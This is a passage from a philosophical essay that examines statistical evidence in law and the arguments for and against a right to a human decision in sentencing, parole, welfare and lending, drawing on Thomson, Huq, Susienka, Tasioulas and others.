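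### Statistical evidence in court

Lawyers and philosophers have long debated cases in which evidence about a group seems to meet the standard of proof but still seems inadequate. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a driver who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi at night, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She cannot see the taxi's colour. Red Cab operates six in ten of the taxis in town that night and Green Cab operates the rest, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the taxi is Red Cab's. A civil claim normally has to be only more probable than not, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

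A higher probability does not remove the unease. In Thomson's other example, Tice and Simonson independently try to kill Summers. Tice fires 95 shotgun pellets and Simonson fires five. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The chance that it was Tice's is 95 per cent. When a researcher asked judges to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", more than two-thirds chose 95 per cent or less. Thomson expects readers to be at least as uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder as about making Red Cab pay. According to Ross, who surveys explanations of this reluctance, psychologists have confirmed that non-philosophers share it.

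These examples challenge Huq's view of accuracy. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases against the Blue Bus Company. In one, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says that a Blue Bus vehicle caused an accident. In the other, there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts typically accept the witness's evidence but not the market share, although the risk of error is the same. Anyone who cares only about the number of errors has to call this irrational.

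Thomson suggests that Red Cab's share of the town's taxis lacks the right causal connection with the accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its taxis was weaving across the road. Thomson calls both "individualized evidence". Neither the market share nor the accident explains the other.

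On this account, statistics can also be individualised evidence. Thomson gives the example of a rejected job applicant who shows that the racial make-up of the employer's staff differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. Individualised evidence is not necessarily more reliable, since eyewitnesses are often wrong. Thomson finds it very hard to say why the causal connection should matter so much. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, part of her answer is that a correct verdict should not be correct just by luck.

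Enoch and colleagues develop a similar idea without relying on causes. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. You may be almost certain that it has lost, but you would be just as certain if it had won, so your belief is insensitive. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper and see that you lost, your belief is sensitive, because the paper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won. Your belief can be sensitive even if the risk of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that you are wrong.

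Huq explains the same contrast with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and it looks blue to her. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Smith says the friend's belief has "normic support", which Huq treats as equivalent to being sensitive to the truth.

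Philosophers disagree about whether sensitivity is the right property. Michael Pardo prefers safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him, but they also doubt that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy. They think a court needs a practical reason to care about sensitivity.

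### Blame, deterrence and forecasts

The practical reason that Enoch and colleagues offer is that insensitive evidence gives people no incentive to behave well. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an agency penalises a claimant if she cheats, *q*₀ the chance that it penalises her if she is honest, and *P* the size of the penalty. Cheating then raises the penalty she can expect by

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *P*.

Suppose the penalty is €1,000. A check that catches 70 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 2 per cent of honest claimants raises a claimant's expected penalty by €680 if she cheats. If the agency instead penalises people for belonging to a group, and she belongs to it whether or not she cheats, then *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal and cheating doesn't raise her expected penalty.

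Huq accepts that sensitivity matters when an authority judges someone's past conduct in order to deter others or assign blame. He does not think it matters for predictions, and most government uses of machine learning in 2020 were predictions. He also argues that deterrence is the state's interest, so a person who has received an accurate decision has no complaint if it fails to deter anyone.

Under his distinction, sensitivity matters for a fraud accusation. Suppose a welfare agency's software accuses a claimant because she has irregular earnings, a new address and a new bank account. In past audits, 90 per cent of claimants with those three features had hidden income. If she were honest, the software would still accuse her. Now suppose the software instead compares her declared earnings with her employer's payroll records and finds €800 that she left out. If she had declared everything,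 it would probably have found no gap. The payroll records can support an accusation in a way the profile cannot, even if the two methods are wrong equally often.

No human judged her case in either version, and an official who accused her because claimants like her usually cheat would also be relying on the profile. People relied on group evidence without an algorithm in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom an American court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. Officers had found the drug on him only once. To estimate the total for sentencing, the court multiplied the amount they found by eight, and after a successful appeal the prosecution used average seizures from other smugglers arrested at the same airport. In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back again because, as Jorgensen reports, the figures concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi specifically.

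The complaint therefore supports a rule against finding anyone guilty of fraud based on a profile alone. The agency could follow that rule with software, and might still use the profile to decide whose payroll records to check.

Huq is wrong, though, to treat sensitivity as only the state's concern. An honest claimant has a strong interest in being able to avoid punishment by staying honest. If the agency would accuse her whatever she did, obeying the law does not protect her. She can complain of this on her own behalf, whether or not the agency cares about deterrence.

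A parole decision is harder to classify because no new crime has happened, so there is no past event for the evidence to be sensitive to. Suppose a prisoner's score puts him in a group of whom 40 per cent reoffend within two years of release. Huq points out that legislatures rely on population data when they require seat belts or vaccinate schoolchildren, and asks why such data should be inadequate for bail and parole. But a seat-belt law uses group data to set one rule for everybody, while a parole board that follows the score uses it to keep particular people in prison. If the board refuses everyone in this prisoner's group, 60 per cent of the people it keeps in prison would not have reoffended within two years.

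Evidence about the future can also be more or less individualised. Enoch and colleagues mention dangerousness among the cases that raise the problem of statistical evidence, and Thomson's causal test applies to forecasts as well as accidents. If the prisoner has written a letter threatening to attack his former wife, an intention to attack her would explain both the letter and a later attack. His childhood postcode has no such connection with a later attack. The letter is therefore a better reason for the board to refuse him parole than the postcode, even if both raised his estimated risk equally.

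Incentives matter in parole decisions too. The risk tools that Chicago's parole boards began using in 1933 counted marital status, work history, arrest record and misconduct in prison. A prisoner could improve his chances by behaving well, but he could not change his work history. Huq's distinction between past acts and predictions therefore matters less than whether a fact depends on what a person chooses to do. A board can take this into account when it decides which facts to count, whether a person or a machine then applies its policy.

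### Paying for what others did

Jorgensen bases her account of the right to individual treatment on much the same difference. She argues that people subject to the criminal law are entitled to a fair share of its burdens and benefits, and that wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. Other philosophers, such as Antony Duff, appeal to a presumption that people are harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen thinks this presumption is part of the answer but cannot explain what is wrong with using risk scores to sentence people already convicted.

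She sets three conditions for using a fact to predict crime. People must be able to control the fact through their own choices. The authority must be open about using it, so that people can avoid it or argue against it. Any extra burdens that people cannot avoid must be outweighed by benefits to those same people, not merely to society. These conditions rule out age, sex and race, as well as signs of disadvantage such as postcode, income, education and earlier contact with the police.

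One objection to openness is that offenders will learn to lower their scores without becoming less dangerous. Jorgensen replies that this happens only when a fact used in the score is weakly connected with crime and easy to change. If the police openly treat large purchases of explosive fertiliser as suspicious, someone who avoids buying it will also find it harder to build a bomb.

The conditions are demanding, and Jorgensen admits that a tool that met them might not predict well enough to be worth using. COMPAS uses up to 137 facts about a person and predicts correctly about 68 per cent of the time. A formula that uses only date of birth and number of convictions does at least as well, but date of birth fails the first condition. Jorgensen concludes that the most common uses of prediction in bail and street crime are unjust, but that prediction may be acceptable for financial fraud, where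 suspects tend to be better off and extra scrutiny burdens them less.

None of this requires a human decision, and Jorgensen applies the same standard to judges. The median bail for American defendants is $10,000, about eight months' income for the typical person in jail awaiting trial. A judge who studied each file carefully and then set bail at that amount would still place the heaviest burden on the poor. Her account is a case for better rules about which facts may count against people and who bears the burden.

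Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), objects that Jorgensen reduces individuality to fairness. Sabera follows the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who holds that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, by giving weight to the choices they have made and recognising that they can choose differently in future. A prediction that lengthens someone's sentence fails to respect their autonomy in this way, even if every fact behind it was within their control. Sabera also doubts that anyone can draw the line Jorgensen needs between what is within a person's control and what isn't. COMPAS, for instance, asks people how often they feel discouraged, and the answer may depend on how others have treated them.

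The second criticism is the better one, because few facts about a person's life are entirely a matter of choice. But Sabera's position would not support a right to a human decision either. Sabera wants courts to punish people only for what they have done, and would allow preventive detention only in rare cases, on the basis of the person's own highly suspicious actions. A judge who adds two years to a sentence on a hunch that the offender will reoffend violates this principle as much as a machine would.

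### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, because every rule fails some people and usually nobody can tell in advance whom. Under this right, a decision-maker may not assume that a rule that works well on average suits the person in question. When the possible harm is serious, it should presume that the person is an exception, and impose the harm only once it is confident enough that they are not.

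How confident a decision-maker must be before applying a rule to someone depends on the harm the decision could do, how closely the rule fits the person's circumstances, and how uncertain the prediction remains. Cen and Raghavan separate uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. In their most extreme example, an authority must decide at a baby's birth whether to confine it for life because it might commit murder. Even with every fact available that day, the authority could not justify confining the baby, because too much would depend on what had not yet happened.

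The right does not guarantee a correct decision, since a careful decision-maker can respect it and still make a mistake. But a court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right of everyone it sentenced, including those who happened to receive the correct sentence, because a coin toss is never suitable for so serious a decision. The right therefore helps people who cannot prove an error, such as defendants in jail awaiting trial.

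Cen and Raghavan use the right to criticise the *Loomis* judgment on COMPAS. Loomis had also objected that the tool took account of his sex, and the court answered that including sex made the tool more accurate. They argue that accuracy across many offenders does not show that the score suited Loomis, and that the court left him to do most of the work of showing that it didn't. They would require the decision-maker to justify the rule before using it. The person affected could then contest that justification, the decision-maker could answer that a change would cost too much or unduly harm others, and the person could propose a better alternative.

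A machine that makes the final decision has to take uncertainty into account, and if a human makes it, the software has to communicate the uncertainty properly. Cen and Raghavan think people are better at absorbing unexpected facts, since most models accept only a fixed set of inputs. But their main legal precedent shows that adding a person is not enough. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because they stopped people from considering the offender's character and circumstances, even though human juries had convicted the defendants. Some juries had refused to convict murderers to avoid triggering an automatic death sentence.

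Cen and Raghavan tell an uncertain decision-maker to choose the less harmful option but give no way to measure harm, which is a weakness in their proposal. In a loan decision, this rule might favour the applicant. In a parole decision, refusal may keep a harmless man in prison, while release may expose someone else to violence. If the board presumes that every prisoner is an exception, it shifts some of the risk to possible victims, who are individuals too. Cen and Raghavan let decision-makers cite harm to others but do not say how much harm would outweigh the presumption.

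### Judging each case on its merits

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues more directly for human involvement. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve "individual justice", the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that courts' growing use of predictive algorithms is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

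If individual justice rules out every generalisation, Schauer's point counts against officials as much as against software. The loan officer cannot assess the hospital stay on its own merits without some idea of how hospital stays affect people's finances. A more modest version of individual justice would let him generalise as long as he stayed open to anything about this applicant that made the usual pattern irrelevant.

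Software with fixed inputs cannot provide this version of individual justice, but a language model that reads the applicant's letter might, so a human may not always be necessary.

Binns also recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that using human judgement unevenly can itself create inequities. Suppose the bank sends an officer only the applications with a risk between 9 and 15 per cent, because those seem the hardest to decide. An applicant with a 12 per cent risk gets the officer's full attention. The software automatically refuses an applicant with a 40 per cent risk, even though any serious mistakes it makes may well be about applicants like this one.

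## Dignity and respect

A language model that read the loan applicant's whole letter and treated her as a possible exception to the usual pattern might reach the right decision for good reasons. Some defenders of a right to a human decision think the bank could still have failed her, because no person judged her. Susienka argues that leaving some decisions graver than loans to AI fails to respect the person affected, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

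This is an intrinsic ground, so it cannot draw much support from cases like Catherine Taylor's, where what troubles most people is the mistake.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's examples include a defendant who receives a life sentence and a patient refused coverage for a life-saving treatment. She thinks someone who appreciates what is at stake for that particular person should make the decision and tell them about it.

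Her argument relies on recognition respect, a term the American philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced in 1977 for the respect due to anyone simply as a person. Darwall contrasted it with appraisal respect, which people earn through their character or achievements. A judge may have no appraisal respect for a man who robbed a pensioner, but she still owes him recognition respect, so she may not mock him or refuse to let him speak. The argument goes roughly as follows:

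1. People who make a high-stakes decision about someone owe that person recognition respect.
2. In such a decision, recognition respect requires somebody to endorse the judgement for this person, aware of what it will mean for their life.
3. Only a moral agent can endorse a judgement in this way.
4. AI systems are not moral agents of the necessary kind.
5. Therefore a purely automated high-stakes decision wrongs the person, even when it is correct.

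Susienka calls this kind of endorsement "bearing the moral weight" of a decision. It differs from accountability for mistakes, which is the more common worry about AI and responsibility. A court might have an excellent procedure for compensating people its software wrongly imprisoned and still have nobody who took responsibility for the sentences the software got right.

### Three identical sentences

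Suppose three men with similar records commit similar robberies, and each receives the six-year sentence he deserves. The first man's judge reads his file, listens to him, and considers that his daughter is four and will be ten when he comes out. The judge decides that six years is still right and tells him why. A computer system sentences the second man after processing an equally full file and a transcript of what he said, and nobody at the court considers whether to adopt its answer. A clerk copies the third man's sentence from a table onto a form, and a judge signs it without reading it.

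The first premise is plausible for all three, but it is equally plausible for a driver who gets a parking fine, since recognition respect does not depend on what is at stake. The stakes can, however, affect how much respect requires. A council respects the driver well enough if it fines her under a fair rule and lets her appeal, even if no one reflects on what the fine means for her life. If respect required personal endorsement of every decision, the argument would support a general right, but it would also imply that most parking fines wrong the people fined.

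The third man's case shows that the second premise applies to human judges as well as machines. Nobody endorsed his sentence either, so if the premise is true, his judge wronged him much as the court wronged the second man. Susienka seems to accept this. She warns against making moments of great moral importance merely bureaucratic, and thinks recognition also fails when a community divides responsibility among so many people that no one feels it. On her account, then, the wrong is the inattention, and full automation is one way to guarantee it.

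This is awkward for a right to a human decision, because the third man formally had one and gained nothing from it. The argument supports a right to an attentive human decision, which is more expensive and much harder to enforce. Susienka could point out that the careless judge might do better tomorrow, whereas the system can never bear the weight of a sentence. That may help future defendants, but it doesn't help the third man, whose hearing is over.

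If both judges read out the same thoughtful statement, drafted by a clerk, the first and third men would leave court feeling equally respected, and the third might not know that anything was wrong. So if the careless judge did wrong the third man, being respected cannot be the same as feeling respected. Software may become very good at making people feel heard, but on this view that would not replace a person who takes their situation seriously.

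Opponents can reply that people can show this respect in advance. For Darwall, recognition respect meant giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. A sentencing commission can do that by capping sentences, excluding facts such as race, making allowance for dependent children and guaranteeing an appeal. Its members do not know the second man, but they have asked what the state may fairly do to anyone in his position. The court would then respect him by applying their policy, whether a judge or a computer worked out the result.

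Susienka considers a similar suggestion, that giving everybody an AI judge would treat them all as moral equals. She answers that it would treat them all the same without recognising any of them as a vulnerable human being. The US Supreme Court's rejection of mandatory death sentences in *Woodson* gives her answer some support, but American law allows mandatory prison terms, including life sentences for adults. A judge who has to impose a term she thinks unjust may feel keenly how serious it is, but she can hardly endorse it.

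The third premise depends on what it means to be aware of a sentence's effect on someone's life. If awareness means having the relevant facts and letting them influence the result, the system may be aware, because it took the daughter into account. Susienka means more than this, and writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold".

The premise is too strong as a claim about feelings. A judge with thirty years' experience may feel very little and still study every file. It would be odd to say that she wrongs defendants on days when she is numb but not on days when she is upset. The premise is more plausible as a claim about responsibility. An attentive judge takes responsibility for the sentence and is ready to explain and defend it as her own choice.

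In support of the fourth premise, Susienka argues that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share, though she grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. Philosophers disagree about whether machines could ever make moral judgements. She adds that even if a machine could bear the weight of a decision, we would still have to ask whether to give that decision to something without the obligations people have to one another. So more capable AI would not necessarily defeat her argument.

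### A judge who can answer for the sentence

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas defends human judges on related grounds. He thinks we rightly care about how a decision is made as well as its result, and he compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Patients want the most accurate diagnosis and have little reason to mind whether a doctor or a program produced it. But he argues that replacing a human judge with a robot would sacrifice the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he regards as central to the rule of law, even if the robot's sentences were less biased and more consistent.

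His comparison suggests that high stakes alone do not make a human decision necessary, since few things matter more to people than whether they have cancer. The important difference seems to be that a sentence acts on the defendant and condemns him for what he did, while a diagnosis finds out something about the patient. If a doctor has to bear the moral weight of anything, it is the choice to give or refuse a treatment, not the reading of a scan.

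In a lecture the following year, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) gave a fuller account of what a robot judge would lack, including answerability. Punishment treats the offender as a rational agent who is responsible for his actions, which is why we do not punish small children or animals in the same way. Tasioulas suggests that the fullest form of this respect also requires a sentencer who can take responsibility for inflicting the punishment. The people who design and install a sentencing system have some responsibility for its results, but it is divided among many people and is more remote than a judge's responsibility for sentencing a particular man.

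The other is solidarity. Judges and citizens both use their reason to understand the same law, so citizens can anticipate what judges will do, and each recognises the other as capable of following it. Tasioulas thinks an identical sentence can mean something different when it comes from a machine, because a machine cannot express fellow feeling.

He finds some wisdom in the view of offenders who told the psychologist Mandeep Dhami that they preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.

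Unlike the second man, the third man has a particular person who is answerable for his sentence. He can demand to know why his judge signed the form unread, and she cannot honestly say that somebody else sentenced him. The second man can blame the officials who bought the system, but only for their general policy. Still, having a particular person to blame is a fairly small benefit to a man who does not dispute the length of his sentence.

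Tasioulas leaves open how much weight answerability should have in any given case, and accepts that solidarity may lose all its value where the law is grossly unjust or judges systematically depart from it. He also sets out the case for AI judges fairly. Courts have a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 80 million in Brazil, and one American judge admitted 5 per cent of asylum seekers while another admitted 88 per cent. Someone who spends years in jail waiting for a judge, or is deported because of which judge heard the case, can also complain of disrespect.

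### What dignity means

Huq objects that "dignity" cannot justify a right until someone defines it. A 2011 survey of US Supreme Court opinions found that the justices used the word in five ways: for the status of institutions, equality, liberty, personal integrity and collective virtue. Schopenhauer called it "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Some philosophers have been more precise. Martha Nussbaum explains dignity through the capabilities that people need to live well, and Jeremy Waldron through the rejection of certain kinds of social rank. But Huq thinks neither idea is obviously central to disputes about algorithms.

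The objection works well against people who simply call automated decisions undignified. If dignity means equality or liberty, for instance, none of the three robbers has a complaint that the others lack, because they were treated equally and lost the same amount of freedom.

Courts have sometimes given dignity a definite enough meaning to strike down a law. Huq mentions a German act of 2004 that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this violated human dignity, because the state would be treating the people on board as objects and depriving them of their rights.

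This ruling gives less support to a right to a human decision than it appears to. The German act reserved the order to shoot for the defence minister or a deputy, so a human would have made the decision, perhaps after agonising over it and fully aware of what it meant for the passengers. The court still found a violation. Its reasoning limits what a state may do to people, regardless of who decides, and gives no reason to think that a machine treats a man as an object by passing the sentence he deserves.

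Critics of Huq can answer that Susienka does say what she means, since her second premise defines what respect requires clearly enough to distinguish an attentive judge from a careless one. Elsewhere she favours a broad conception of dignity while the debate about AI is at an early stage. That leaves her more exposed to the objection, but the premise doesn't depend on it. The premise is weak because it lacks independent support. She mostly relies on readers agreeing that someone facing a life sentence deserves to have a person take it on as their own judgement, and an opponent who disagrees will find little to change their mind.

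### Humiliation by officials

Huq also objects that the dignity argument assumes, without evidence, that human decision-makers treat people with more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in a few minutes. The person has to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger, who may be prejudiced or just dislike them, and other people may be listening. A woman claiming disability benefit might much rather describe her incontinence to a program at home than to an official across a counter.

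Huq presents this as plausible but cites no study of how claimants feel. Many people say they prefer human decisions, as the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment did, but those participants were not imagining a rude official. Huq's example is realistic enough to show that contact with a human does not guarantee dignity.

A critic can accept this and reply that the official's contempt presumably hurts because he is another person, whose opinion of the claimant matters. A program can frustrate her, but it cannot look down on her. If his contempt matters for this reason, his respect should matter too, and an agency that replaces him with a program removes the chance of either.

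Some claimants would gladly accept that exchange. Susienka recognises that people whom the courts have treated with bias might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to stop them having one. This suggests a right that the person affected can waive. Such a right would meet much of Huq's objection, because no one would have to face a human official. But it could not justify a ban on machine sentencing that applied even to defendants who wanted it.

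Tasioulas expects sceptics to say that he compares real AI systems with ideal judges. He replies that his argument depends partly on what we can reasonably hope for. Human judges often fail to explain themselves or to show any solidarity with the people before them, but it makes sense to hope that they will do both, and it makes no sense to hope for this from an AI system. This is a good reason to keep trying to improve the courts, but a weaker reason to insist on human decisions where an agency gives its officials four minutes for each case and doesn't intend to hire more officials.

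### Respect and custom

Huq suggests that the demand for a human is a preference that may pass. This also bears on dignity, because people express respect partly through customs. Addressing defendants by number in court would insult them today, but might not in another society. If machine sentencing is degrading only because of such a custom, the right to a human judge will last only as long as the custom does.

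Even if an act is insulting only because of custom, it is still an insult while the custom lasts. Someone who spits on a grave is not excused by the fact that burial practices vary. A defender of the right to a human decision could therefore accept that the right depends on custom and still insist that courts respect it now.

Susienka wants a firmer basis, because she thinks people might come to accept automation and still lose something important. In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She suggests that this may reflect how far people have come to mistrust one another, and does not treat it as permission to make the change. Tasioulas thinks people's sense that algorithms are dehumanising points to a real value. He disagrees with Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* (2021) appears to treat it as a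 psychological tendency with doubtful moral force.

Feelings can reveal values, but they can also mislead, as when many men felt degraded by taking orders from a woman. A defender of the right needs a reason that would still hold if people stopped minding machine decisions. Punishment may supply one. If punishing someone involves condemning him, and only people can condemn one another, then a machine can imprison him but not condemn him, even if he is used to machine decisions. Opponents can reply that the state condemns him and the system only calculates the length of the sentence, much as a printed letter can convey a judgement without making one. In any case, this reason applies to criminal punishment and to few of the other decisions that a general right would cover.

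### Systems that people could endorse

Respect may instead depend on which system an authority chooses and how the authority uses it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, propose a "Reasonable Endorsement Test", which an action passes only if everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse principles that permit it. They base the test on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means and on the work of later philosophers, including John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who looked for principles that people could justify to one another. A person can endorse a principle because it fits her own values or because it offers fair terms of cooperation. A teacher might therefore endorse a rule allowing schools to dismiss ineffective teachers, even though she could lose her job under it.

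They apply the test to IMPACT, the teacher-evaluation system in Washington, D.C., that Vredenburgh also criticised. The city's schools dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5 per cent in 2011. For many teachers, a large part of the score came from a model that used annual tests to estimate the teacher's contribution to pupils' progress.

Rubel and colleagues argue that teachers could not reasonably endorse this system, for four reasons:

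- **Reliability:** the American Statistical Association found that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers, and warned that the models' estimates have large errors.
- **Responsibility:** scores could reflect hunger, illness or unstable housing among pupils. In the city's poorest ward, 88 per cent of pupils came from low-income families.
- **Stakes:** a low score could end a career.
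- **Relative burden:** the system probably hurt minority teachers more, because they more often worked in the poorest areas.

Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well in classroom observations that evaluators asked to film her as an example to others. In the same year, the test-based part of her evaluation lowered her overall score to average.

Rubel and colleagues think teachers might endorse even an unreliable model if schools showed them the scores privately and did not use them to promote or dismiss anyone. On this account, an authority can often show respect by changing what a system measures or what it does with the results, without having a human decide each case. Opponents could similarly argue that the state may have already respected the second robber by choosing the sentencing system, if that system is reliable, counts only facts for which he is responsible and does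 not burden some groups more than others.

Critics can point out that Rubel and colleagues call their criteria necessary but not sufficient, so a system that meets all four may still be impermissible. Defendants might also refuse to endorse any principle that lets a machine decide how long they spend in prison. We cannot use the test to determine whether that refusal is reasonable unless we already know how much having a human sentencer matters.

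Scanlon's approach does, however, direct attention to the burdens on everyone involved. Suppose that judges give excessive sentences to 10 defendants in every 100, and that a system does so to only 4. Requiring judges would then give six more people excessive sentences. Scanlon's approach compares the strength of individual complaints rather than simply adding up gains and losses. A man who spends an extra two years in prison seems to have a stronger complaint than a man who serves the right sentence without anyone having endorsed it. The requirement would be difficult to justify to the six unless judges were nearly as accurate as the system.

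Letting each defendant choose would make a human decision easier to justify, because those who chose a judge would knowingly accept the greater risk of an excessive sentence. But if judges were also more likely to release dangerous people early, victims would bear a risk they had not chosen.

### The power to override

Many laws address worries about automation by letting an official override the system. Susienka admits this looks like a reasonable compromise but doubts it is enough. She expects officials to use the power rarely, because they face psychological and institutional pressure to agree with the system, and because changing their incentives would probably reduce the savings from automation. She quotes a 2019 Council of Europe study in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that such officials may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

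The prediction that officials will rarely intervene is too sweeping, since bail judges often overrule risk scores. Her doubt about whether the power to intervene protects dignity is more persuasive, because someone can have the power to change a decision without endorsing it. The third robber's judge would still have failed him by never opening his file, even with the power to change his sentence at the press of a button. A law that requires only a human with the authority to intervene does not give people what her argument says they deserve.

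Susienka's argument may still permit a good deal of automation. A judge could receive a proposed sentence from the system, study the file, agree with the proposal and take responsibility for it. This judge would satisfy the second premise even though the system reached the answer first, because Susienka objects to people who report an AI's conclusion without adopting it as their own. In practice, a court would find it hard to tell this judge from one who simply went along with the proposal.

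Susienka also describes the wrong as a failure to offer a human decision. If the offer is enough, a court could let the system sentence defendants who were content with that, as long as any defendant could have a judge consider his case afresh before the sentence took effect. This would cost less than giving every defendant a judge, but it would demand more than a right to contest under which a reviewer only checks for errors.

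### How far the argument reaches

Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, which she expects to concern liberty, health and relationships. She gives particular importance to roles such as judge and doctor, because they already carry duties to particular individuals. A judge who lets an automated system decide a sentence gives up a responsibility to the defendant. A bank has no comparable relationship with a stranger who applies for a loan online, so the argument gives the applicant little support. Someone could therefore accept Susienka's argument and still reject a general right.

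However, the role condition excludes less than it seems to, because Susienka also includes the duties that citizens have to one another. If common citizenship is enough, every decision by a public agency meets the condition and only the stakes limit the right. A family that will lose its home if an agency stops its benefit has as much at stake as many criminal defendants, but the official responsible for the claim has never met the family and handles sixty other claims that day.

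Susienka would leave the exact limits to public deliberation. This is a sensible way to write a statute, but it fits badly with a right that people have because of their dignity. The public may care least about the prisoners and benefit claimants who most need protection. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, so other considerations can outweigh the right she proposes, even in grave cases.

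Tasioulas thinks that automated traffic lights and queueing systems may be too trivial for the right to cover. He thinks human involvement matters more when a decision is complex, requires balancing different values, and seriously affects a person's interests or rights. He also suggests that part of the right may be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which ones. Everyone would have this right, but it would not entitle anyone to a human decision in their own case. Opponents of the general right could consistently accept this, because a country could keep judges for sentencing and child custody and automate its welfare system without violating anyone's right.

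Pope Leo XIV insisted on 30 October 2026 that humans must always keep "effective, informed, and responsible" oversight of decisions about people's lives, their freedom and the use of force, according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). His statement came shortly before governments were due to meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The word "always" makes this firmer than Susienka's position, but oversight may require less than a human decision in each case. Officials who tested a sentencing system thoroughly, monitored its results and could shut it down might provide effective oversight without considering individual defendants. On Susienka's account, each defendant could still complain that nobody had taken responsibility for sending him to prison.

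## Moral judgement, mercy and discretion

A judge may take full responsibility for a sentence without understanding what would make it fair. Some defenders of the right to a human decision think that machines lack this understanding and that certain decisions need someone who has it. An abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, lists three possible grounds for the right: dignity, democratic values, and the desire to be judged by an agent who can grasp and explain moral reasons.

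Officials face moral questions in ordinary work. When the American government overpays someone's benefits, it normally asks for the money back. But the Social Security Act lets it waive the debt if the person was not at fault and recovering the money would be "against equity and good conscience". Suppose an agency with a rule like this overpaid a woman $2,400 through its own mistake, and she spent the money on nursing her dying brother. Software can calculate the debt, but someone still has to judge whether it would be fair to make her repay it.

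### What moral judgement takes

Susienka relies partly on a 2015 article about autonomous weapons by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They held that moral judgement requires at least one of four abilities, none of which robots can have, even in principle.

The first is wide reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between general principles and particular cases and revising either until they fit. An official who believes that people should repay their debts, but feels it would be wrong to charge this woman, has to revise one of these views. The second is perceiving facts as moral considerations, such as seeing the brother's illness as a reason for leniency. The third is moral imagination, which might help the official see what repayment would do to the woman or think of a solution nobody has proposed. The last is having moral experiences with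 a particular feel, such as guilt or horror at cruelty.

Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities moral judgement requires, so a machine that has one of them may still lack the one it needs. Language models come closest to having the first, since they can state a principle, identify a case that conflicts with it and propose a revision. Nobody knows whether they have experiences, so the objection is strongest if moral judgement depends on feeling. But in that form it also counts against officials who decide well and feel very little.

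Purves and colleagues also argued that no list of rules can capture morality, because applying any rule well takes judgement. This is a good objection to a program that follows moral rules its designers wrote down, but a weaker one to a language model, which learns from examples and does not rely on such a list.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher whom Susienka quotes, claimed in 2021 that ethics is more personal than science, because how much weight a moral claim carries depends partly on what the speaker has lived through. An astronomer's private life has no bearing on whether she has calculated an orbit correctly. But if a stranger tells a widow to forgive the drunk driver who killed her husband, she may reasonably ask what he knows about it. The same advice would carry more weight from a woman who had lost her son to a drunk driver.

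Sparrow's claim explains moral advice better than it explains official decisions. The woman with the $2,400 debt probably knows nothing about the official's life, and the official's job allows her to waive the debt whether or not she has ever nursed anyone. Life history matters more when a judge condemns someone. A judge who lectures a tax evader about honesty loses much of her moral authority if she hides her own income, though her sentence is still binding.

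### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Purves and colleagues thought that even a machine that always reached the same verdict as a wise official would lack something, because it would not act for the right reasons. They compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who kills only people he may lawfully kill but is unmoved by their deaths. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war. They regarded the failure to act for the right reasons as a serious reason against using such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might be better than human soldiers by enough to outweigh it.

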